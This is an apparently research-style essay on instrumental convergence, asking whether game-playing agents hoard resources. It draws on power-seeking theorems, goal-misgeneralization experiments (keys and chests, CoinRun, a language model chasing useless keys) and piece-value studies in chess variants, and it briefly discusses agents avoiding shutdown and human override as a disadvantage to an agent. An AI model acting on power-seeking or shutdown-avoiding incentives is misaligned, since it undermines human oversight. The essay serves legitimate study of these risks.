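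StarCraft easily meets the conditions. A worker costs minerals but soon brings back more than it cost, and for most goals the extra minerals allow a better outcome than the starting base does. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent will hold a surplus. It guarantees only that the agent will take some resources, and only when having more makes a better plan possible.

The argument depends mostly on these conditions, and whether they hold outside a game is an empirical question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think they usually do, and point out that each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their model implies that an agent will cooperate with others only while cooperation brings in more than taking by force. But the model assumes that the agent can predict the results of everything it does, including how others will respond, and they admit that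 it handles rival agents only under that assumption. The theorem is therefore least sure to apply to a contest between equals.

### How strong the bias is

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts the method of drawing goals at random and finds much less convergence. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. We don't expect any outcome to please Sia more than another, each is equally likely to please Sia more or less than average, and we learn nothing about how much Sia likes one outcome from how much Sia likes the others. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, each has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being the one Sia prefers, even if one of them is seizing resources. With three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best.

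Gallow does find some biases, including one towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait, so Sia will probably wait. This agrees with the fork. But a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards resources or even survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again after surviving each round. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that chooses a plan at the start will probably play.

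Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. A billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's aims, but the money isn't worth the years it would take to earn. Likewise, an agent that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only be delayed by gathering resources first. And a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

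The 3/4 probability also depends heavily on the assumption that a goal values each outcome independently of the others. If goals nearly always value A, B and C alike, as a traveller might value three identical hotel rooms, the three draws are effectively one, and the probability that going right is best falls to about 1/2.

The best reply to Gallow is that a game supplies the details that the general argument leaves open. Gallow's results cover any decision, and Gallow stresses that Sia's behaviour will depend on the particular decision. In StarCraft we know how many minerals a worker costs and how soon it gathers that many, so we needn't guess whether gathering is worthwhile. The bias can also be large when one branch has many more end states than the other. With 99 distinct end states on the right and one on the left, and rewards drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the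 best end state is on the right with probability 0.99. This reply succeeds for particular games, but it makes the strength of the bias depend on their mechanics, and it gives no reason to expect an equally strong bias elsewhere.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on distributions over goals. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that the human ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction". *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model at different stages of training, concludes that objections like Gallow's do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". That seems right for games too, where experiments are needed to find out how often agents gather resources,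 even if theorems show that gathering them would serve many goals.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis but argues that its predictions are limited. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the other's range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, even at some small risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney suggests that having more money, energy or computing power roughly fits the second case.

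Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict, without further knowledge of the agent's goals, which one it will probably choose. With four outcomes, the proof's example works as follows. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and face equal chances of the other three. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Take one agent that is satisfied with any outcome but one, and another that is satisfied with only one:

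| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: utility 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: utility 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best outcome. Ranking the two options by power would not predict both choices.

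Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Convergence predicts little in a world with many agents of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up attractive alternatives such as a quiet life.

In StarCraft, a player who has destroyed the enemy's army has almost absolute power over the map. Early in the game, though, neither another worker nor another soldier clearly gives a player more power, since each allows things the other doesn't. Defenders of convergence can reply that their case needs only the choices where one option clearly gives more power. An agent that never gathers minerals, for example, soon can't build anything, which hinders almost every goal that involves changing the map. But defenders can't claim that convergence explains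 how large an economy an agent builds, because that depends on its particular goal and its opponent.

### From what would help to what agents do

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent's goals and what the agent will pursue also applies to the theorems. In Thorstad's example, an agent assigns a value of 3 to being shut down, 2 to each of two states in a left room, 1 to each of two states in a right room and 0 to everything else, so it chooses to shut down. It would go right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, and left if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s. Most permutations of its values favour staying on, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares it to someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Reversing that preference is also a permutation, but it does not follow that the person could easily have become a robber.

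A second objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose the shutdown state were replaced with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, moves freely and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it over entering either room. Thorstad offers defenders a dilemma. If most agents would really enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see that its states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the argument that they will avoid shutdown.

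Defenders can answer the first objection by agreeing that anyone who knows an agent's values should predict its behaviour from them. The theorem is useful to someone who doesn't know the values, or who wants to know how common a tendency is among possible goals, which is what the rules-only and convergent readings disagree about. Turner and Tadepalli's result also brings the argument closer to training, since it concerns how a change in the reward changes the policy that training produces, but it leaves open which goals training tends to produce. Thorstad's examples of misdirected training include an agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests, and counting permutations would not have predicted that it would pursue keys in particular.

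The Dreamland objection calls for conceding that the count should cover only differences that a goal could plausibly depend on. A thousand ways of counting sheep hardly differ in that sense. A StarCraft economy gives access to armies, buildings and map positions that differ more. But the mathematics does not determine which differences matter, so someone has to judge.

### A game that pays only for winning

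In a strategy game that rewards only winning, the reward function is 1 for final states in which the agent has won and 0 for all others. The theorems concern what happens when someone moves those 1s to other final states. Most final arrangements of a StarCraft map contain more buildings and units than a player can build with the starting minerals, so an agent rewarded for reaching one of them would usually have to gather more minerals first. The argument resembles the one about leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge. It is plausible for StarCraft but has not been proved.

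Winning is not convergent in the same way. A StarCraft match ends when a player loses their last building, so a player about to destroy that building faces a choice like the fork. Destroying it ends the match in one particular arrangement, while holding back keeps many other final arrangements possible, including later victories. By the same count, most goals would favour holding back. Defeat also ends the match, so most goals would favour avoiding it. An agent with a randomly chosen goal is unlikely to aim for a quick win. It would tend to build an economy and protect itself, and might well leave a beaten opponent alive.

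None of this answers the critics' point that AlphaStar's behaviour is poor evidence for convergence. The case for convergence in StarCraft rests on the game's mechanics, which anyone can examine without training an agent. Critics can also accept that case and reply that the designers built a world in which nearly everything requires minerals. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations as well as goals, and the theorems apply only to situations that meet their conditions.

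The theorems also leave out much of what makes these games hard. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, whereas a StarCraft player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Their agent also acts alone, so an opponent can appear only as a fixed part of the environment, but in self-play the opponent keeps learning. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, a gap that later work on POWER with two agents addresses. Their results therefore support the claim about hoarding much better than the claim about denial.

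The theorems also describe an agent that does what is best for its current goal. If the goal changes and resources no longer help, such an agent stops gathering them at once. The theorems give no reason to expect the same of a neural network trained for months in games where gathering almost always helped.

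## The case that training turns a useful move into a habit

An agent that trains on StarCraft II for months gains from extra minerals in nearly every match, so always gathering them would serve it almost as well as gathering them only when they help. The rules-only and convergent readings both assume that the agent learned to gather only when it helps, while on the habit reading it may have learned to gather regardless. The rules explain why it learned to gather, but we can't tell from them what it will do once gathering stops helping.

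Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can end this way. They compare the goal a designer rewards with a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour in most, but not all, training situations. Suppose an agent's return always lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy lowers it in only a share α of training situations. An agent that always pursues the proxy then falls short of the best average return by at most α. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so if α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce such an agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which of two policies with nearly equal returns an agent learns depends on which is easier to learn.

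### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested an agent in a game where gathering stops helping, an idea they credit to a 2019 proposal by Barnett. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests and picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so collecting keys is purely an instrumental goal.

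During training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so no key was surplus, and an agent that went after keys and opened chests along the way did very well. The researchers then tested the agent, without further learning, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys are useless.

The agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, so it had not just memorised a few routes. In the key-rich mazes it still navigated competently, but it routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The game displays the keys an agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened. It may have mistaken the pictures for real keys, but that doesn't explain why it kept pursuing keys when it already had some to use.

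This is surplus holding, and neither of the other readings predicts it. The extra keys earned no reward and did not help with the goal the agent had trained for. A defender of the rules-only reading can answer that the training rules made keys worth collecting and that the agent had no chance to learn otherwise. That is true, but a defender who says so has accepted the main claim of the habit reading, that training turns a useful move into a habit.

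The strength of the habit is uncertain because Langosco and colleagues describe what the agent did but do not count its surplus keys. The 2019 proposal suggested writing two programs by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, and checking which of them the trained agent resembles more. Some of the over-collecting also lost the agent little reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 100 steps late loses only about 10 per cent of its reward, so an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest makes a small mistake by the standard of its training. The games in which the agent never went back to the chests are clearer failures. Since the agent was alone in the maze, the experiment is evidence about hoarding but not about denial.

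### How much experience removes the habit

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in key-rich ones. They then mixed a few key-rich mazes into training. Under ordinary training, agents kept pursuing keys at the expense of chests until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were key-rich.

Other games needed less variation in training. In a maze game where a piece of cheese usually lay on a dish, agents learned to go for the cheese rather than the dish once the two were apart in about 1 per cent of the training mazes. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the far right end, the agent learned to run there and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels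 greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method that keeps returning to the levels where the agent has the highest regret, meaning its result falls furthest short of the best possible one. An agent that ignores chests has high regret in key-rich mazes, so it trains on more of them. The most flexible version of the method prevented the problem even when only one in 100,000 of the original mazes was key-rich, provided a separate program calculated the best possible result exactly. When the method had to estimate the best result from scores agents had already achieved, that version did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. High scores are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low in key-rich mazes.

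These results suggest that a StarCraft agent could keep a habit through training only if it rarely did much harm. Players who let minerals pile up tend to lose to players who spend them, and self-play includes many such matches, so a habit of saving is unlikely. Continuing to mine is probably a mistake less often. If a frozen StarCraft agent has a habit, it is more likely to be steady gathering than saving.

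### Mistaking value for reward

A key in the chest game gives no reward, but having one is valuable because the value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there on. An agent that doesn't distinguish value from reward will pursue keys for their own sake.

The learning algorithm could encourage this even though the reward is correct. The agents in keys and chests had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return. The algorithm reinforces an action when things turn out better than the critic predicted, and the comparison includes the critic's new prediction for the state the agent has reached:

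δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after it. When the agent picks up a key, r is 0 but V rises, because a chest will probably open soon. So δ is positive, and even before any chest opens, the algorithm reinforces going to the key. This was useful in training, because nearly every key led to a chest. A critic trained without spare keys is unlikely to learn that their value depends on the number of chests left. Langosco and colleagues offer a related explanation, that keys gave the agent more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

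The confusion can also enter the reward itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a proxy reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V* that a state has for an agent acting optimally. Apart from a change of scale and a constant, their proxy is:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

β is the degree of confusion. At 0 the proxy is the true reward, and at 1 it is the value function.

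Their example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or go on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, M, and sends the agent straight back to the waiting state. If M = 100 and ε = 1/1,000, a full round takes about 1,002 steps on average and earns 99, or roughly 0.1 a step. If the proxy wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, an agent that stays there forever earns 5 a step by the proxy, compared with about 0.1 for going round. By the true reward it gets −1 a step, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

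"Misalignment From Treating Means as Ends" names two properties that make an environment prone to this problem: states with a high reward are hard to revisit, and some valuable states with a low reward are easy to revisit. Dota 2 roughly fits, since a team can win a match only once but can gather gold throughout. OpenAI Five's designers rewarded gold directly, although its value lies in helping a team win. They limited the damage by shrinking every reward except the one for winning as the match went on, and by subtracting the enemy's rewards, so prolonging a match to collect gold would have gained little. But this kind of training still rewards gathering gold as though it were an end, so it gives an agent little reason to treat gold only as a means.

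Many systems learn from a reward function that a program has estimated from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. People often prefer the clip that ends closer to success, but the standard method assumes that they judge only the reward earned within each clip. It therefore assigns the states near success a reward of their own. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. It then treats a state's usefulness for earning later reward as reward in itself.

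Their example from a real system is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get the key that completes the level. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on this game with a learned reward function instead of the game's score. The learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward, but nothing forced the agent off the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

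The ladder supports the habit reading less than the surplus keys do. The agent on the ladder was collecting the reward its trainers had set, much like the StarCraft agents that left their workers to mine because doing so raised the Blizzard score. In keys and chests, the agent pursued the wrong thing even though the reward was correct. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

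### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or out of habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by feeding it until it is full or by making the food cause nausea, and returns the rat to the lever. No food arrives during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that was pressing for the food stops, while one whose pressing was set off by the sight of the lever carries on.

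Machine learners should do better or worse on such a test depending on what they store, according to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024). A model-based agent plans with a stored model of what its actions lead to and what each state is worth. If one state loses its worth, the agent changes one entry and its plans change with it. A model-free agent stores only the results of past learning, such as an estimate of how good each action is. If a state loses its worth, the estimates for every action that used to lead there become wrong, and the agent needs a lot of new experience to correct them. OpenAI Five's algorithm was model-free, so we should expect it to adjust slowly if gold lost its use.

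The animal test does not transfer directly to a frozen agent. A rat that has eaten its fill can feel that it no longer wants food, but a frozen agent receives no sign that a researcher has changed only the reward function, so any frozen agent will carry on as before. Keys and chests avoids this problem because the agent can see that there are few chests left.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the test for machines. They want to study compulsive behaviour in people, but the design would suit hoarding too. Two identical copies of an agent learn by reward to give certain responses to certain cues, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The researchers then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback.

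An agent that carries on could be doing so for two reasons. It may have only a weak record of which response leads to which outcome, or it may have an overly strong link from the cue straight to the response. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from the two explanations:

| Test | Weak record of outcomes | Overly strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Carries on after either | Carries on only after long training |
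| Ask which response earns which outcome | Answers poorly | Answers well |
| Switch off the link from cue to response | Still carries on | Stops |

They rely most on switching off the link, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence. That test requires planning and habits to occupy separable parts of the agent's network, which may not be the case in an ordinary game-playing agent. For language models, they also recommend a comparison with an untrained copy that reads a description of the training. If the copy behaves the same way, the behaviour may come from what the model has read about habits.

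Studies of people give some reason to doubt that long practice alone creates a habit. Schulz and Scheuber describe a study by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required, and failed each time. If machines resembled people in this respect, months of StarCraft would not be enough to make gathering automatic.

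Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's actions could conflict with its own estimate of value. In CoinRun, the critic predicted the highest return when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent guided by its critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This shows that an agent can continue an action after its own prediction of reward has started to fall, though it was not a devaluation test because the researchers had not made the outcome worthless.

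### Whether knowing better is enough

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to want keys for their own sake, but doubts that modern systems would. Language models are trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge, and any current one can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about the strategy, it answered that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive because the game rewards only opened chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become less likely as systems grow more capable and encounter a wider range of environments, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

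The results on mixed training partly support this. Agents stopped over-collecting keys once they had trained on enough mazes with keys to spare. But variety alone did not prevent the habit, which persisted even after training on 100,000 different mazes when none had spare keys. A language model's varied training text may supply the missing experience or only descriptions of it.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it knows the strategy is bad, but not that it would avoid the strategy in play. Schulz and Scheuber raise a similar doubt about language models that fill in anxiety questionnaires, since a model can give the answers its training text makes likely whether or not it has anything like anxiety. Finding out what a model does with a useless key requires letting it play.

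Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model moved one step at a time through a maze written out as text, with instructions that explained what keys and doors were. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of 100 runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the best route were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The key added no steps to the route, but the model reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without the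 key, in 71.4 per cent of runs against 75.5 per cent.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override the association. If so, this is a kind of habit, although it probably came from text and not from rewards for collecting keys. Some of the wrong moves may also have come from an inaccurate internal map of the maze. In mazes without keys, the researchers reconstructed a rough map from the network's internal activity and found that, on average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on that map. An inaccurate map less easily explains why most of the detours led towards the key.

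Thorstad could reply that in the maze with the door removed, GPT-OSS-20B left the useless key alone in 83 per cent of runs and nearly always reached the goal, far better than the agent that chased pictures of keys. GPT-OSS-20B is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be less easily distracted. But Thorstad's earlier claim was that any current language model can explain the mistake, and GPT-OSS-20B probably could have too. Arghal and colleagues did not ask it to, and Thorstad did not have GPT-4o play the game, so neither result shows how often a model that can explain the mistake still makes it.

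## Does hoarding depend on how the game is scored?

The maze agent that collected useless keys had never earned a reward for a key. Researchers can run a similar test on a larger scale in strategy games. They can stop rewarding an agent for resources, or change what counts as winning, and see whether it still gathers resources. If agents hoard only because they are rewarded for resources, they should stop once that reward is gone. If they hoard because resources help them win, they should continue until the victory condition makes resources useless.

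### Dota 2 without a reward for gold

OpenAI Five earned a reward for every unit of gold, so we can't tell from its play what it would have done without one. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was for winning or losing. They also made it discount the future less, with a γ of 0.99996 instead of the roughly 0.9993 used for a comparison agent with the shaped reward. A win 20,000 steps away counts for about 45 per cent of its full value at the higher γ and less than a millionth at the lower one.

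Berner and colleagues rated their agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where an agent that plays at random scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80 per cent of games. The win-or-lose agent reached 155. A bot with hand-written rules that can beat beginners but not amateurs reaches about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions reached 254. The win-or-lose agent needed far more experience than the comparison agent to reach the same level. Berner and colleagues were surprised that it succeeded. After watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights later on.

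So an agent doesn't need a reward for gold to play competent Dota 2. Berner and colleagues published no figures for how much gold this one gathered. It probably gathered some, since heroes without items are weak. But its play was poorer in the early game, when heroes depend most on killing creeps for income. Killing enemy heroes also brings a lot of gold, so an agent that had learned only to fight would have collected gold as a by-product. And because a script bought the items, any gold the agent earned made its heroes stronger, whether or not it had learned what gold was for. Gold per minute for the two agents, at the same rating, would have shown whether this one gathered much.

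OpenAI Five is weak evidence that a reward for gold produces heavy gathering. Early versions preferred group fights to gathering gold and fell far behind when opponents avoided those fights. Later versions gathered when they were losing and pressed their advantage when they were ahead. The final agent hoarded less than human players, using up its resources more readily while they tend to save theirs in case a better opportunity comes.

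### How AlphaZero came to value pieces

Chess provides clearer evidence, because researchers have examined what a network learned when it was rewarded only for the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The resource in chess is material, meaning the pieces a player still has. Players have no income and get a new piece only by promoting a pawn, so hoarding means keeping pieces.

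AlphaZero's network estimates, for any position, how the game is likely to end. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, saved copies of the network at different stages of training and tried to predict each copy's estimate from the pieces alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b)

Each d is the difference between the two sides' counts of one kind of piece (pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen), and each w is the weight that best fits the network's estimates. The constant b allows for a general lean to one side, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Although nobody had given AlphaZero the piece values that chess books teach (roughly 3 pawns for a knight or a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), the weights had settled close to them after about 128,000 of the million training steps.

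McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with broader measures from the chess engine Stockfish, such as material, king safety and piece mobility. Material became a useful predictor first, at about 16,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Before he knew these measurements, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between saved copies of AlphaZero and saw the same order. The copy from step 16,000 misjudged exchanges and lost pieces. The copy from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of material but lost to the copy from step 64,000, partly because it underestimated long-term sacrifices. The copy from step 128,000 could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra pieces.

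AlphaZero learned to keep its pieces and then learned when to sacrifice them, as we would expect if keeping them was an instrumental goal. An agent that valued pieces for their own sake would have had no reason to learn to sacrifice them. This gives little support to the idea that agents hoard out of habit, but it doesn't refute that view, because clinging to pieces loses games of chess and training could have corrected such a habit many times.

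McGrath and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis finds correlations and can't establish which concepts the network uses. The network could be tracking something that usually accompanies extra pieces. Their method also counts only the difference between the two sides, so it can't separate the value of hoarding, such as keeping a knight, from the value of denial, such as taking the opponent's.

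Better evidence that the pieces themselves matter comes from Pav (2025), *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*. Pav removed one or more pieces from one side's starting position and had Stockfish play against itself. The 461,000 games included some with no piece missing. Starting without a queen lowered a player's strength by about 460 rating points, and starting without a knight lowered it by about 250. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so the side without its queen usually lost.

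### Changing the rules of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers retrained AlphaZero under nine altered sets of chess rules. They estimated the value of each piece by predicting the results of 10,000 fast games per version from the piece counts. In ordinary chess, a queen was worth 9.5 pawns and a knight 3.05. When pawns could also move sideways, which made them more useful, a queen was worth only 5.92 pawns and a knight 1.8. The rules clearly affect how much each piece is worth, but in all nine versions every other piece remained worth more than a pawn.

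Most of the nine changes concerned how pieces move, but one changed the victory condition by making stalemate, a position in which a player who isn't in check has no legal move, a win instead of a draw. AlphaZero took advantage of this, ending 37.2 per cent of its decisive games in stalemate. The piece values barely changed, with a queen at 8.96 pawns and a knight at 2.95. Pieces that help to trap a king evidently also help to leave an opponent without a move.

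Another version allowed players to capture their own pieces, which ordinary chess forbids. AlphaZero did this in 52.5 per cent of games but only 0.7 per cent of moves. Nearly 87 per cent of these captures gave up a pawn, often to open a line for an attack. An agent that had learned to value material for its own sake would have had little reason to make such moves.

All nine versions are still recognisably chess, and a player wins most of them by attacking the enemy king. They show that material stays valuable under moderate rule changes. Losing chess changes the victory condition much more than these versions do.

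### Losing chess

In losing chess, also called antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces or by having no legal move left. The king has no special status and can be captured. Players must capture whenever they can. Without this rule the game would hardly work, because neither side would take the pieces the other offered.

Pav estimated what a piece is worth in this game from human play on Lichess, a free chess site. The method relates the result of a game to the difference in pieces at some moment during it, while allowing for the players' ratings. This matters because a stronger player tends both to reach better positions and to win from them. After removing positions in which a capture came next, Pav had about 1.6 million games of losing chess and 3 million of ordinary chess. The values are in rating points, and a negative number means that having one more piece than the opponent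 goes with losing:

| One extra piece | Ordinary chess | Losing chess, any stage | Losing chess, around move 7 | Losing chess, around move 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 68 | −49 | −33 | −81 |
| Knight | 195 | −38 | −38 | −101 |
| Bishop | 214 | −58 | −68 | 21 |
| Rook | 311 | −51 | −80 | 98 |
| Queen | 650 | −67 | −52 | −57 |

An extra queen multiplies the odds of winning by about 42 in ordinary chess but cuts them by about a third in losing chess. This clearly supports the critics' view that a game's rules determine whether a resource is worth having.

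In the late-game figures, however, bishops and rooks become an advantage. Pav points out that being left with only pawns near the end is especially dangerous because they can move in so few ways. A rook can still choose between many squares, so it may help a player avoid unwanted captures and arrange the loss of the remaining pieces. A defender of the convergent reading could say that even a player who aims to lose every piece benefits from keeping some options open. But the queen, which has the most moves, remains a liability throughout, probably because captures are compulsory and a piece that can reach more squares can be forced into more of them.

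These figures come from human players and the positions they happened to reach, and Pav thinks the arrangement of the pieces matters more in this game than their number. However, evidence from learning programs supports the same conclusion. Droste and Fürnkranz used reinforcement learning from self-play to find piece values for three variants, including suicide chess, a form of losing chess. The values they found were quite different from the standard ones, so self-play evidently has no built-in tendency to reproduce the values of ordinary chess.

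Losing chess is one of the exceptions that Arbital and Bostrom allow for, so it doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. But a single game that someone invented by reversing the goal of chess can't show how common such exceptions are.

### A survey of 695 board games

The widest survey of the question is *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used Ludii, a computer system that holds playable versions of more than 750 games, mostly traditional board games. They kept the 695 in which two or more players take turns and no information is hidden. They wanted a program that could pick a good strategy for a game it had not encountered before.

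Each of their agents looked two moves ahead and chose the move that led to the best position according to a single preference, or heuristic. The agents didn't learn. One preferred positions in which it owned more pieces than its opponents, and another preferred to own fewer. Other pairs of agents preferred more or fewer legal moves, or being nearer to or farther from the centre of the board. One agent had no preference and rated every position at 0. In each game, the researchers played every agent against opponents with the other preferences and averaged its win rate. If a preference made no sense in a game, such as preferring a high score in a game without scores, they counted it as performing like the agent with no preference.

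| What the agent preferred | Average win rate, preferring more | Average win rate, preferring less | Games in which it was the sole best (more / less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces owned | 62.09% | 39.88% | 181 / 12 |
| Legal moves | 57.75% | 43.58% | 65 / 13 |
| Progress towards completing lines | 54.86% | 44.28% | 73 / 3 |
| The game's own score | 49.83% | 47.39% | 17 / 0 |
| Nothing | 48.52% | – | 0 |

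Wanting more pieces was the most successful preference. Agents with it won nearly 14 percentage points more often than agents with no preference, while agents that wanted fewer pieces won almost 9 points less often. Wanting more pieces was also the sole best preference 15 times as often as wanting fewer. If hoarding were useful only in a few games like chess and StarCraft, we would expect the results for the two preferences to be much closer.

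Results varied considerably around the average. Wanting more pieces was the sole best preference in only 26 per cent of the games, so in most games some other preference did at least as well. The collection also includes 88 games of the mancala family, in which players sow seeds around a ring of holes, and 85 race games, such as backgammon, which combine dice with a fixed track. Chance often decides a turn in a race game, which probably moves every preference's results towards the middle. A player wins backgammon by taking all their own pieces off the board, so owning fewer pieces might help in games of this kind.

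One limit of the survey is that its agents search only two moves ahead, their own move and one reply. They can grab a piece that an opponent has left exposed but can't carry out a long plan, so a preference for material may help them more than it would help a strong player. AlphaZero's later versions beat its earlier ones partly by giving pieces up.

The agents also compared their own pieces with their opponents'. In many board games a player captures a piece without gaining it, so an agent can get ahead by removing its opponent's pieces. The 62.09 per cent therefore combines hoarding with denial, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing one agent that counted only its own pieces and another that counted only its opponents' would separate the two.

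The most serious limit is that people designed these games. A game in which pieces were useless, or in which the best plan was to throw them away, would usually be dull, and few people would have played it long enough for it to become traditional. The 695 games are also not independent, since whole families share most of their rules. The collection is wider than the contests that made AI systems famous, and it includes many victory conditions other than destroying an enemy, but it is still a sample of goals that people have found fun to compete over. The count of 181 to 12 is therefore weak evidence about the ratio among all the goals that someone might give an agent.

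### A chess engine rewarded for advancing its king

A more direct test of convergence would keep a game's rules but replace its goal with one unrelated to winning. The modified Stockfish that earned the $100 in the dispute over Civilization IV came close to this. Its programmer, who had no interest in instrumental convergence, wanted to produce fake games that made a notoriously bad opening, in which the king advances immediately, look strong.

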